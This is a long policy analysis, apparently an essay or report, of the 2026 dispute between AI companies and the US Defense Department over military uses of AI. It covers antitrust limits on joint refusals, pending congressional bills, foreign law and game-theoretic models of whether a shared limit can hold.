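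The developers eventually signed a common document on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in a voluntary White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these deals with military use, so the accord does not appear to limit what the Department may do with the companies' models. An auditor might conceivably check whether a company keeps any promises it has made about surveillance.

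### When competitors may refuse together

A company acting alone can usually turn down a customer, but competitors that agree to do so risk violating the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to a boycott of a government in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). In Washington, D.C., about 100 private lawyers handled most of the cases in which the city paid for a poor defendant's lawyer. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 for other work. In September 1983, about 90% of them stopped taking new cases to force a raise. The courts nearly broke down, and within about two weeks the city had raised the rate to $35.

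The lawyers argued that low fees were depriving poor defendants of a proper defence. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that the raise had improved the defence of the poor, but it still held the boycott illegal. The lawyers were competitors who had agreed to withhold their services until they got a higher price. Although their customer was a government, the Court treated this as price-fixing, which is illegal without any inquiry into whether it did good or harm.

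If AI companies jointly refused certain uses without asking for more money, a court might look more closely at the effects before condemning them. But in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers, although they had not fixed a price. The dentists said insurers might use the X-rays to deny necessary care.

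The companies' best argument would be that competing for the Department's business is unsafe, because each company will feel pressure to drop its limits and people may get hurt. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from competitive bidding because low bids might lead to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that Congress had already chosen competition, and that anyone who thinks competition is too dangerous in some trade should take that up with Congress.

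The penalties include a criminal fine of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for its executives. The government can also sue for three times what it lost as a customer. The Justice Department could bring a case against the companies over their refusal to sell to the Defense Department, and both departments answer to the same president.

The companies could reply that theirs was a political boycott. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants to press for racial equality, and the merchants later sued them for lost earnings. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott.

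AI companies have a better claim to this protection than the Washington lawyers had. The Court distinguished the lawyers' boycott from the one in Mississippi largely because the lawyers stood to gain financially. Companies that refused the Department would give up sales, though each would also gain by no longer risking the loss of the Department's business to a rival with looser terms. The companies would also be competing sellers, while the boycotters in Mississippi were customers.

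A moral motive does not always protect a boycott. In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled against dockworkers who had refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan, even though they sought no money. The Court applied labour law, so the ruling doesn't settle how antitrust law would treat AI companies. The Court does not seem to have decided an antitrust case in which competing sellers refused to sell to a government purely on moral grounds.

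Lobbying is much safer. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Court has generally let competitors petition the government together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals. The trade associations' letters and briefs are examples, as is a July letter that Microsoft organised in defence of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, 235 companies backed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. Four days after the letter's date, Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, reported that a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed a separate petition. The developers could likewise lobby together for a law against the two disputed uses. But they couldn't together refuse to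 sell until Congress passed it, since the Washington lawyers lost their case on much the same distinction.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers a narrower exception. It is better known for letting the president make companies give priority to defence orders. The employees said the Department had considered using it against Anthropic, and Altman said in February that the Pentagon shouldn't be threatening companies with it. The Act also lets competitors make "voluntary agreements" for national defence under government supervision, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. The attorney general has to find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The government also has to sponsor the agreement, so it could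 cover companies that agreed on limits with the Department but is of little use to companies that want to refuse the Department something.

The table applies these rules to each form of a common line.

| Form | Ban on joint refusals | Political-boycott protection | Lobbying protection | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching commitments made independently | Lawful, because no company has agreed anything with a rival | Unnecessary | Covers any appeal to the government that goes with them | Unnecessary |
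| Joint refusal | Probably illegal, even for reasons of safety | Possible but doubtful, because the companies are competing sellers | Does not cover the refusal itself | Applies only if the government sponsors the agreement |
| Standard contract terms | Fairly safe as a recommendation, risky if the companies promise to insist on them | Same doubts as for a joint refusal if the terms are binding | Covers a joint proposal that the government adopt the terms | Could cover terms that the government sponsors |
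| OpenAI's equal-terms request | Low risk, because OpenAI asked the customer and has no known agreement with a rival | Irrelevant, because OpenAI is not boycotting anyone | Probably covers the request | Unnecessary |
| The Department's working group | Lawful as a discussion, but not as cover for a side agreement to refuse | Relevant only if the members start a boycott | Covers advice to the Department | The Department could turn the group into a sponsored agreement |

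Matching commitments are lawful only if the companies make them independently. Google's leaders could have read the employees' letter, seen that Anthropic was refusing, and independently decided to refuse as well. The employees don't sell models, so their letter was not an agreement between sellers. But if Google's chief executive had then called Altman and said that Google would hold out as long as OpenAI did, and Altman had said yes, that could have been such an agreement.

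Saying the same thing in public may not be safe either. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only competitor to end a price war. That case was about prices, but a chief executive who announced that her company would refuse the Department "if the others do" would run a similar risk.

A century ago, ten companies that distributed about 60% of American films agreed to deal with cinemas only on a standard contract, which sent disputes to arbitration. The Supreme Court held this agreement illegal in *Paramount Famous Lasky Corp. v. United States* (1930), even though standard contracts and arbitration can both be useful. AI companies would be legally safer if they published a model clause and left each developer free to change or ignore it, but the clause would then do less to stop any of them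 from giving in to a government's demands.

The legal protection for lobbying is a little less certain than usual for OpenAI's request and for a jointly proposed contract clause, because lower courts have disagreed over whether it applies in full when the government is acting as a customer rather than a lawmaker. If the working group ever meets, the presence of officials won't protect a private deal between its members. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that encouragement from government officials was no defence for oil companies that had propped up prices, because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

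Companies that wanted more certainty could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. But the department is part of the administration that blacklisted Anthropic, and the companies would be asking it for permission to refuse the administration's military requests together.

### Whether suppliers should bind an elected government

Legal issues aside, a common line would strengthen Michael's complaint that it is undemocratic for a company to limit the military, because the Department would have no other seller. If every capable developer refused to help with a surveillance program that Congress allowed, a handful of executives would have stopped it.

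The executives could also extend their joint refusal beyond the two disputed uses. They could withhold their models from a war they disliked, or until Congress dropped a tax on data centres. Someone who trusts Amodei's judgment about surveillance may not trust the combined judgment of every company that would have to take part.

Supporters of a common line can reply that it would bind the companies but not the government. Congress could pass a law requiring developers to supply the Department, and the courts would decide whether it was constitutional. The Department could also train its own model or use an open-weight one. If all the developers refused, the question would go to Congress, and Michael himself says Congress should be making these rules.

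This is a good reply if the government has time. Passing a statute or building a comparable model could take years, and until then the companies' refusal would work much like a ban. The city of Washington could also have hired other lawyers eventually, but its courts were near collapse within days.

Supporters can also point out that the Department is an enormous customer, able to punish any company that refuses alone, which fairly describes what happened to Anthropic. That is a reason to restrain the Department, but not necessarily to let its suppliers combine. The Court did not excuse the Washington lawyers for combining, although they also faced a single powerful customer.

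The democratic objection is weakest against commitments that each company makes separately, because the Department can still try to persuade any one company to sell. Such commitments are also the easiest to break, since the Department needs only one capable developer to change its mind.

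## The case for leaving the limits to law

If Congress set the limits by statute, it would avoid the two main problems with a shared policy among the companies. Competitors would face no antitrust risk because they would not have to agree with one another, and voters could remove the people who chose the limits.

Several Democratic senators took this view soon after the Department blacklisted Anthropic. Adam Schiff of California said there was an "urgent need for guardrails" and began writing a bill, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced one on 17 March. *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, 2026), a summary of her bill, argues that some command decisions are too risky and consequential for machines, whatever AI's merits in making decisions. This goes further than Amodei's objection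 to autonomous weapons, since a more reliable model could remove his objection.

The Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen argued in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that contracts are no substitute for rules that can keep up with AI in war. She objected that OpenAI and the Department had negotiated their safeguards in a hurry, behind closed doors and without oversight from Congress. Duffy had also said that Congress should set the limits.

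Anthropic is the company closest to this view. Amodei said that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, which suggests that he would need a contract term less if Congress acted. Michael also says that Congress should make the rules, but he and Amodei disagree about what a company may do in the meantime.

### How a statute removes the competitive problem

Suppose the Department wants a model to profile every resident of Phoenix from purchased location records. If Google refuses and OpenAI agrees, Google loses the contract and the Department gets its profiles anyway. But if a statute forbids the Department to make such profiles with any model, OpenAI can't win the work by agreeing, and Google loses nothing by refusing. Neither company needs to know what the other would do. The next administration would also have to obey the statute until Congress changed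 it.

A legal limit works only if the buyer can't waive it. Slotkin's bill forbids autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight, but lets the secretary of defense waive the ban in writing, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). If the secretary waived it for a particular drone, the Department could again ask each developer in turn to supply the software, and a developer that declined could lose the work to a rival.

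The statute also has to cover the agency that is buying. Slotkin and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, who introduced a stricter bill in June, both wrote their limits for the Department of Defense. If the Department of Homeland Security wanted the Phoenix profiles, the developers would compete for that sale as before.

### What the executive can change alone

If Congress wrote Directive 3000.09 into a statute, the Department could no longer rewrite it alone. So far Congress has mostly asked for information. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces these requests through three successive annual defence acts. The first required a briefing on any change to the directive, and the second required yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on autonomous weapons the Department approves or deploys. The third required written notice within 30 days of each waiver, with the reason and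 expected duration.

The Department doesn't have to update the notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected, and Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to close that gap. But even with a perfect notice, Congress would learn only what the Department had already done.

The executive can also act while Congress is still negotiating. The Senate's draft defence act would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems. Vincent reported that the leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon effort behind Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command, were setting deadlines for that command before Congress had passed the act.

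The White House used the same freedom to oppose suppliers' limits in NSPM-11. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts "for default or for convenience" with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Ending a contract for default treats the supplier as having broken it, which can count against the supplier when it bids for other work. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year but must report them to the president's science and national security advisers, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

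### A clause for the civilian agencies

The administration also tried to extend its standard beyond the military. In early March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide contracts that civilian agencies use, proposed a clause for AI purchases that would require sellers to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful government purpose. The clause would also bar models from refusing tasks because of a seller's discretionary policies.

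A benefits agency might, for example, want a model to score every claimant for likely fraud and cut off payments to those with the highest scores. The clause would override any requirement in the developer's usage policy that a person review such decisions, but the agency would still have to obey any law that required a review.

The GSA extended the comment period into early April. Contractors' lawyers objected that the clause would make AI resellers responsible for models they neither build nor control. Commercial products usually come with the seller's own terms, so the clause also fits poorly with Congress's preference for commercial technology, which the trade associations cited in their June brief. It is unclear whether the GSA ever adopted the clause.

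The agency had already shown it could act quickly against one supplier. Harris and Cho report that it announced Anthropic's removal from its AI platform and government-wide contracts after Trump's February order, then restored the company after Judge Lin's first ruling. A clause in every contract would apply to all suppliers at once, as a statute would, but a later administration could drop it without Congress's approval.

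### The bills of 2026

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is the most detailed of the bills on surveillance. It would forbid the Department to use AI to match the identity of an American in the United States across datasets, map their movements or contacts, give them a threat score or compile a dossier on them. Because the ban covers querying and analysing information as well as collecting it, the Department couldn't avoid it by arguing that it already owned the data, as it might under OpenAI's contract.

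The bill makes an exception for protecting troops and bases against a "specific, credible, and articulable threat". The analyst who wants to rank visitors to a protest group's office before soldiers arrive in an American city would have to identify such a threat. A visit to the office would not be enough, because the bill also forbids using AI solely on the basis of activity that the First Amendment protects. If one member had threatened to bomb the barracks, she could probably investigate that member, but she would struggle to justify ranking everyone who came.

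Gillibrand would ban the development, purchase and use of autonomous weapons, with some exceptions. One allows defensive systems that an operator can halt and that target objects rather than people, to protect a staffed "installation" or a crewed vehicle from a sudden or massed attack. Michael's laser against a drone swarm would qualify if an operator could halt it. A Golden Dome interceptor protecting Chicago might not qualify unless an operator chose each target or group of targets, because a city isn't clearly an installation.

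Gillibrand's bill also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, but only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. This addresses a problem Tan describes, in which the military fields a weapon that can operate fully autonomously but is semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy. A promise to leave the autonomous mode switched off would not be enough to qualify for the exemption.

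Her bill had no cosponsors when she announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the Senate's defence act, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 8 June, would regulate the design of autonomous weapons instead of banning them. The Department would have to name a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and keep records of how the system selected its targets. A drone that lost contact with its operator could not pick new targets by itself. This would be a real disadvantage for the military, since enemy jamming of radio links is one of the best reasons to want an autonomous drone.

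Schiff's rules cover weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets as well as those that attack targets. But software that an analyst uses to produce a list of targets may not count as a weapon system. The proposal in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* is meant to close this gap in Directive 3000.09.

On 4 June, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a third bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. Slotkin's bill would forbid using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, and Gillibrand's would also forbid using it to select their targets. None of these bills seems to have become law on its own.

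### The defence authorization act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) nearly every year, so senators who want to restrict the Department often try to add their terms to it. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version for fiscal 2027 on 10 June. According to Liang, the sections on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority included them in the base text. Slotkin took this as a sign of agreement between the parties. She told NOTUS that a controversial provision would not have been included (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

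The committee would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and make the phrase more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Department would have to keep records of target selection, test systems against adversaries who adapt, and report failures and near misses to a central repository. The committee would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still allow its use for nuclear targeting.

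The draft does not go as far as Anthropic's two exceptions. Liang writes that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. If the draft had been law in February, Anthropic would still have been asking for stricter terms.

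Basumallik and colleagues found that the draft also doesn't directly address the deputy secretary's power to waive the directive's review. If that power survives, the Department could still bypass part of the new law.

The House version mostly leaves the details to the Department. It would give the Department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. It would also require the Department to write guidelines for AI that supports planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. These guidelines would apply to the target-list software that Schiff's bill may miss.

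The House passed its bill on 22 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) gives the vote as 216 to 212, and MeriTalk gives it as 219 to 206. The Senate never debated its own bill. A vote to move ahead with it on 14 July failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed, and Senate leaders withdrew the motion nine days later, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

In mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise between the two texts. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary funding for the Department was due to run out on 11 December. In early December, congressional leaders still had not released a final text, so the public did not know which of the AI provisions had survived.

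Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish them by 3 January. Democrats would then write the next drafts, and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee again. Supporters of stricter limits might gain from a delay, but Trump would still be president and could veto a bill that restricted his administration too much.

### Rules in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act, the world's best-known law on AI, does not settle this question because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin concludes that a European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, and would have no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to.

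That is mostly right, although European governments have other ways to punish a supplier. The EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement lets a ministry exclude a bidder it considers too unreliable to rule out security risks, and the bidder can contest the decision. Using this power against a company because of its usage policy would stretch the directive, much as critics say Hegseth stretched the American statutes.

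France's main AI developer, Mistral, has chosen to work with the military. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. Mistral could have declined, and would ordinarily have lost only the business. But if the nation faces a serious threat, the government can requisition a company's services by decree. Refusal would also have little effect on the military's use of the open-weight models Mistral has already released, since the ministry can run those without the company's help.

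Britain relies on voluntary agreements. The government signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They mainly concern public services, economic growth and AI security, and don't require either company to accept military uses. A developer can therefore refuse, and the defence ministry can buy from someone else. Under the Procurement Act 2023, ministers can also bar a supplier from public contracts as a threat to national security, but the supplier can appeal to a court.

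Britain's dependence on American suppliers complicates this. Rosen writes that Anthropic's models reach the Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir, and that the American designation could affect allies that have built those models into joint programmes. A British minister might be happy with Anthropic's terms and still have to remove Claude from a system shared with the Pentagon.

Chinese law gives developers much less room to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and people who obstruct that work can face detention or prosecution. A separate law on national defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian resources. The intelligence law doesn't explicitly require a company to build a model for an autonomous weapon, and a company might quietly delay or claim that its product is unsuitable. But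 it could hardly rule out certain military uses in public and then sue the defence ministry for punishing it.

According to Rosen, Chinese commentators linked to the state have presented the American dispute as proof that China's system works better. That system may supply the army more dependably, but it also shows that a law binding every supplier at once can remove their limits on military use as easily as it can protect them.

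### Objections to waiting for Congress

Congress is slow. The bills on AI weapons appeared only after the Department had blacklisted Anthropic, and the definitions in a statute could go out of date as models change. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rules should expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revise them. That would help keep the definitions current, but if Congress failed to agree on new rules, the limits would lapse and the Department could go back to asking each company what it would accept.

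Someone who wants Congress to decide can reply that the annual defence act gives lawmakers a regular chance to update the law. That reply leaves open what a developer should do before the first law passes.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because few members of Congress would ever hear of it if the Department misused a model on a classified network. To address this, Gillibrand's bill would require the Department to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deploys a high-risk category of AI, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. The notice would have to describe the tests and name the people accountable. That is more than a supplier can usually learn, and Congress can hold hearings or cut off money if it objects to what it learns.

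A law would still depend on the Department to report honestly and test well. Liang notes that the Senate committee would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. Tsotniashvili, one of the experts interviewed by Small Wars Journal (2026), supports putting the directive into law but warns that, without ways to hold people accountable, Congress may preserve only "the appearance of human control". For example, an officer who clicks "approve" every few seconds might meet the requirements of a badly written law.

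Congress may also permit what some companies now refuse. The Senate committee's draft would permit lethal autonomous weapons that meet its conditions. If it became law, Michael could say that elected representatives had considered such weapons and approved them, and Anthropic could no longer say that Congress had not caught up. A critic named González, writing in Responsible Statecraft, called it misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation will "prohibit" the military's use of AI. He has a point about the weapons provisions, which have waivers and exceptions, but Gillibrand's limits on profiling Americans are real prohibitions.

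One reply is that a statute can set a minimum and leave companies free to set stricter limits. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that as a weapon becomes more autonomous, its developers' decisions do more to determine what happens. A developer that knows its model mistakes tractors for rocket launchers has a good reason to keep it out of a drone, even one that Congress has allowed. But a law that restricts only the Department wouldn't protect that developer from losing the contract or being punished under NSPM-11 for refusing.

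## Does separate bargaining weaken a shared limit?

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. In a storm, the water comes over the lowest wall and floods everyone, however high the other walls are. He called this a weakest-link problem.

A limit that AI companies share can fail when a single company agrees to cross it. If xAI alone agreed to profile the residents of Phoenix, and its Grok model were good enough for the job, the other companies' refusals would not protect those residents.

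The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" feared that separate bargaining would break the limit, because no company knew what the others would do. The limit can break this way even if every company wants it, but only under certain conditions, which are easier to see in a numerical example.

### A model with numbers

Suppose several AI companies must each decide, without knowing the others' decisions, whether to accept any lawful use. A company that accepts gets 10, whatever the others do. A company that refuses gets 50 if all the others refuse too, because the Department then has to buy on the companies' terms. If even one other company accepts, a company that refuses loses 30, because it has lost the contract and annoyed a large customer, and the Department goes ahead with the surveillance anyway. These invented numbers represent everything a company's leaders care about, including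 revenue, conscience and the risk that engineers will quit.

Every company here would do best if all of them refused. But whether one company should refuse depends on q, its estimate of the chance that all the others will. Refusing is worth 50q − 30(1 − q) on average, and accepting is worth 10, so refusing is best only if q is at least (10 + 30)/(50 + 30), or 0.5.

With two companies, each does better to refuse only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to refuse. With four, a company needs all three of the others to refuse, so if it treats their decisions as independent, it must think each one at least 79% likely to do so. With eight, the figure is 91%. If a Google executive thought each of three rivals 75% likely to refuse, there would be only a 42% chance that all three would, and she would do better to sign.

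If the same things sway all three companies, multiplying their separate chances of refusing may understate the chance that all three hold out. A public outcry, for example, could make them all more likely to refuse together.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes. With the same preferences, the companies all refuse and get 50 if they expect one another to refuse, or all accept and get 10 if they expect one another to accept.

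If the companies instead decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones did, all of them refuse. When everyone else has refused, the last company gets 50 for refusing and 10 for accepting, so it refuses. The company before it can work this out and refuses as well, and so on back to the first. This is the best case for the employees' argument, because the payoffs are the same as before and only the companies' ignorance of one another's choices could have broken the limit.

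This depends on every company valuing the limit, though. If one company doesn't value it, that company will take the 10. The others must then choose between losing 30 and gaining 10, and seeing one another's choices doesn't help them.

The Department can also punish companies that refuse. A penalty of 20 on every refuser, even when all of them refuse, raises the required chance from 0.5 to 0.75. Once the penalty exceeds 40, accepting is better even for a company that is certain the others will refuse. A penalty that applies only when some rival accepts can't have that effect, because a company certain that its rivals would refuse would still refuse. But if a company lost 350 instead of 30 by refusing while a rival accepted, it would have to be 90% sure that all the others would refuse before refusing itself.

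A company that accepts alone might also get far more than 10, since it would have no rivals for the Department's business. Suppose it gets 70, while each company still gets only 10 if all accept. Each company then does better by accepting, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it, because even a company that was sure its rivals would refuse would do better to accept.

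Some changes to the numbers would not weaken the limit. If the suppliers are poor substitutes for one another, the Department may still need a holdout's model after signing with the others, and the holdout may lose little by refusing. If the Department needed the model badly enough to leave the holdout with 15, the holdout would refuse whatever its rivals did.

The table gives the chance of refusal that a company must assign to each of the others before refusing is its best choice.

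| Version | Two companies | Four companies | Eight companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Refusing costs nothing even if a rival accepts | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Every refuser pays a penalty of 20 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Refusing costs 350 if a rival accepts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Every refuser pays a penalty above 40 | No trust is enough | No trust is enough | No trust is enough |
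| A company that accepts alone gets more than 50 | No trust is enough | No trust is enough | No trust is enough |

### Buying off one party

So far the Department has made every company the same offer. Economists have studied a more cunning bargainer, a dominant seller that signs exclusive contracts with its customers. *Naked exclusion in the lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2011) sets out the theory, which Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley published in 1991 and Segal and Whinston extended in 2000.

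An established seller faces a newcomer with lower costs. The newcomer must sell to both buyers in the market to cover its fixed costs. If the established seller can pay just one buyer to promise not to deal with the newcomer, the newcomer stays out and both buyers keep paying the monopoly price.

In the version Boone and colleagues tested, each buyer earns 500 points if the newcomer enters and 165 if it doesn't. A buyer who expects the other to hold out will therefore want more than 335 to sign. The seller earns 500 minus its payments to the buyers if it keeps the newcomer out, and 50 if it doesn't, so it can afford to pay that much to one buyer but not to both.

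If the seller approaches the buyers in turn, it should have to pay almost nothing. The first buyer knows that if he says no, the seller will offer the second buyer enough to make her sign. He'll face the monopoly price either way, so he is better off accepting any payment, even a single point.

The AI dispute reverses the roles. The Department is a buyer dividing its suppliers, and the shared limit takes the place of the newcomer. But the same tactic undoes the good result for companies that decide in turn. Suppose the Department would offer the last company 51 instead of 10 if all the others had refused, and that company would accept. The company before it would foresee this and take its 10 rather than lose 30, and so would the first. The Department never has to pay the 51, as long as the companies believe that it would.

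Three of the theory's inventors, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, warned in *Naked Exclusion* (2000) that such contracts are profitable only under limited conditions, because they normally cost a firm too much.

Secrecy complicates the strategy too. In *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015) asked what happens if each buyer sees only its own offer. Suppose everyone expects the seller to pay the first buyer in full and the second nothing. The seller could secretly offer the second buyer a token sum. The second buyer would accept, assuming that the first had already accepted the seller's terms, and the seller would no longer need to pay the first buyer in full. Because the seller would want to abandon the original plan in this way, that plan can't be a stable outcome under the usual assumptions about what buyers believe.

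But Miklós-Thal and Shaffer found that the seller could still get buyers to sign without paying them if each buyer expected the others to sign. So an AI company that can't see its rivals' contracts has less reason to fear that the Department has paid one of them generously. It can still give in, though, because it expects the others to. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer left open what happens when a bargainer makes secret offers in sequence, which is closer to what the Department did.

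Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009), in *Divide and Conquer*, analyse the tactic more generally, using the stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Someone who would lose if a group cooperated can sabotage its communications, or bribe or penalise some of its members. They also discuss when dividing a group is good for society. Breaking up a cartel usually is, and Michael could say the same about dividing a group of companies trying to dictate terms to an elected government. The model can help predict whether a limit will hold, but it doesn't show whether holding it would be good for society.

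### What people did in the laboratory

In June 2010, Boone and colleagues had 198 students at the University of Copenhagen play the exclusion game for money. Each game had one seller and two buyers, and the students played twenty rounds with changing partners. The seller always made its offers to both buyers at the same time. It kept the newcomer out in 53% of games when the offers had to be the same and in 59% when they could differ, which wasn't a significant improvement.

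Approaching the buyers in turn made a clear difference. When the seller did this, it succeeded in 81% of games if the second buyer could see the offer made to the first, and in 74% if not. Boone and colleagues suggest that buyers can hope to hold out together when they decide at the same time, but not when they decide in turn.

When the seller approached the buyers in turn, it paid about 250 points on average, although in theory it should have paid no more than one. First buyers almost never accepted an offer of 35 or less. Once a first buyer had signed, though, the seller offered the second an average of less than 6 points.

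In earlier sessions, the students first played the game in which both buyers got the same offer. Approaching buyers in turn then raised the seller's success only if the seller kept the first offer secret. Boone and colleagues think the buyers may have got used to better results in the first game and held out for them in the second. Their later sessions, in which each student played only one version, are better evidence on the effect of approaching buyers in turn.

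Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, had already tested a version with simultaneous offers, in which some pairs of buyers could exchange non-binding messages before deciding. When the seller had to treat both buyers alike, the messages helped them keep the market open and led the seller to make more generous offers. When the seller could treat them differently, the messages led it to buy off one of them more often. An earlier working paper on the same experiment, also titled *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2008), also reports that secret offers made it harder for the seller to keep the newcomer out profitably.

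A different experiment is closer to the Anthropic dispute, because one player gains when the leader attacks another. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, let a leader take money from one of two players and give the other a small share. The victim lost 6, and the leader gained 3 and passed 1 of it on. The attack failed only if both players paid to challenge it, which a beneficiary who cared only about money would never do. Cason and Mui ran 42 sessions of a repeated version with 378 people.

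Leaders tended to turn on beneficiaries who had challenged them. In one set of repeated games, nine leaders who attacked in the first round were challenged only by the beneficiary, and eight of them attacked that beneficiary next. When Cason and Mui shuffled the players' labels so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted, joint resistance in the later rounds rose from 8.4% to 24.8%.

Messages between the two players also helped, and the beneficiary's message mattered more than the victim's. Joint resistance succeeded in at most 4% of cases when the beneficiary didn't signal an intention to resist, and in 48% to 70%, depending on the version, when both players signalled it. These players could only choose between two possible messages. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui (2015) found that successful joint resistance rose from 15% to 58% when players could write to each other freely.

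### How far this carries over

The most useful result for the companies is that talking helps, but antitrust law makes it the hardest for them to use. The players in the laboratory were free to make one another any promises they liked. The law therefore helped keep the companies from coordinating, whatever the Department intended.

The buyers in the theory also don't compete with each other for business, although each loses if the other signs. OpenAI, however, stood to gain customers from Anthropic's exclusion, which makes the dispute less like a stag hunt and more like a prisoner's dilemma. In this respect, the experiments may understate how difficult the companies' position was.

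In the theory, an exclusive contract is also final, and a buyer has either signed one or not. The theory doesn't cover a supplier like OpenAI, which amended its agreement within days and says it accepted the Department's standard while keeping its own limits. The percentages from Copenhagen are also a poor guide to how likely Google was to sign, because students playing for an average of €19 don't have boards, shareholders or staff who might resign. The general lesson that people hold out less often when someone approaches them one at a time seems safer to use.

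### The talks in February 2026

The companies started with different positions. According to Semafor, OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful uses" for its models on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform, after months of internal debate. People familiar with the decision said the company was comfortable with this because of the many safeguards built into its models. One source told Axios that the standard hardly mattered there, because people would mostly use the models to make PowerPoint slides. Classified work was where the companies' limits might prevent some uses.

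In mid-February, officials began telling reporters what Anthropic's three rivals would accept. An official told Axios that one of them had agreed to the Department's terms and that the other two were being more flexible than Anthropic. Later, a senior official said the administration was confident that both would agree, even for classified systems. Sources familiar with those talks told Axios that it was "not nearly that clear-cut". OpenAI's spokesperson said only that classified work would need a new or modified agreement, and Google declined to comment.

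In the model, a statement like the official's lowers q for both Google and OpenAI. Neither company could check the statement, because neither saw the other's drafts.

A source identified xAI as the company that had agreed, which removed part of the uncertainty, and a defence official confirmed the deal on 23 February. If xAI was a capable enough supplier, the limit had already failed, as it does in the version where one company puts no value on it. But according to Axios, nobody saw Grok as a wholesale alternative to Claude, so the Department still had a reason to want OpenAI or Google.

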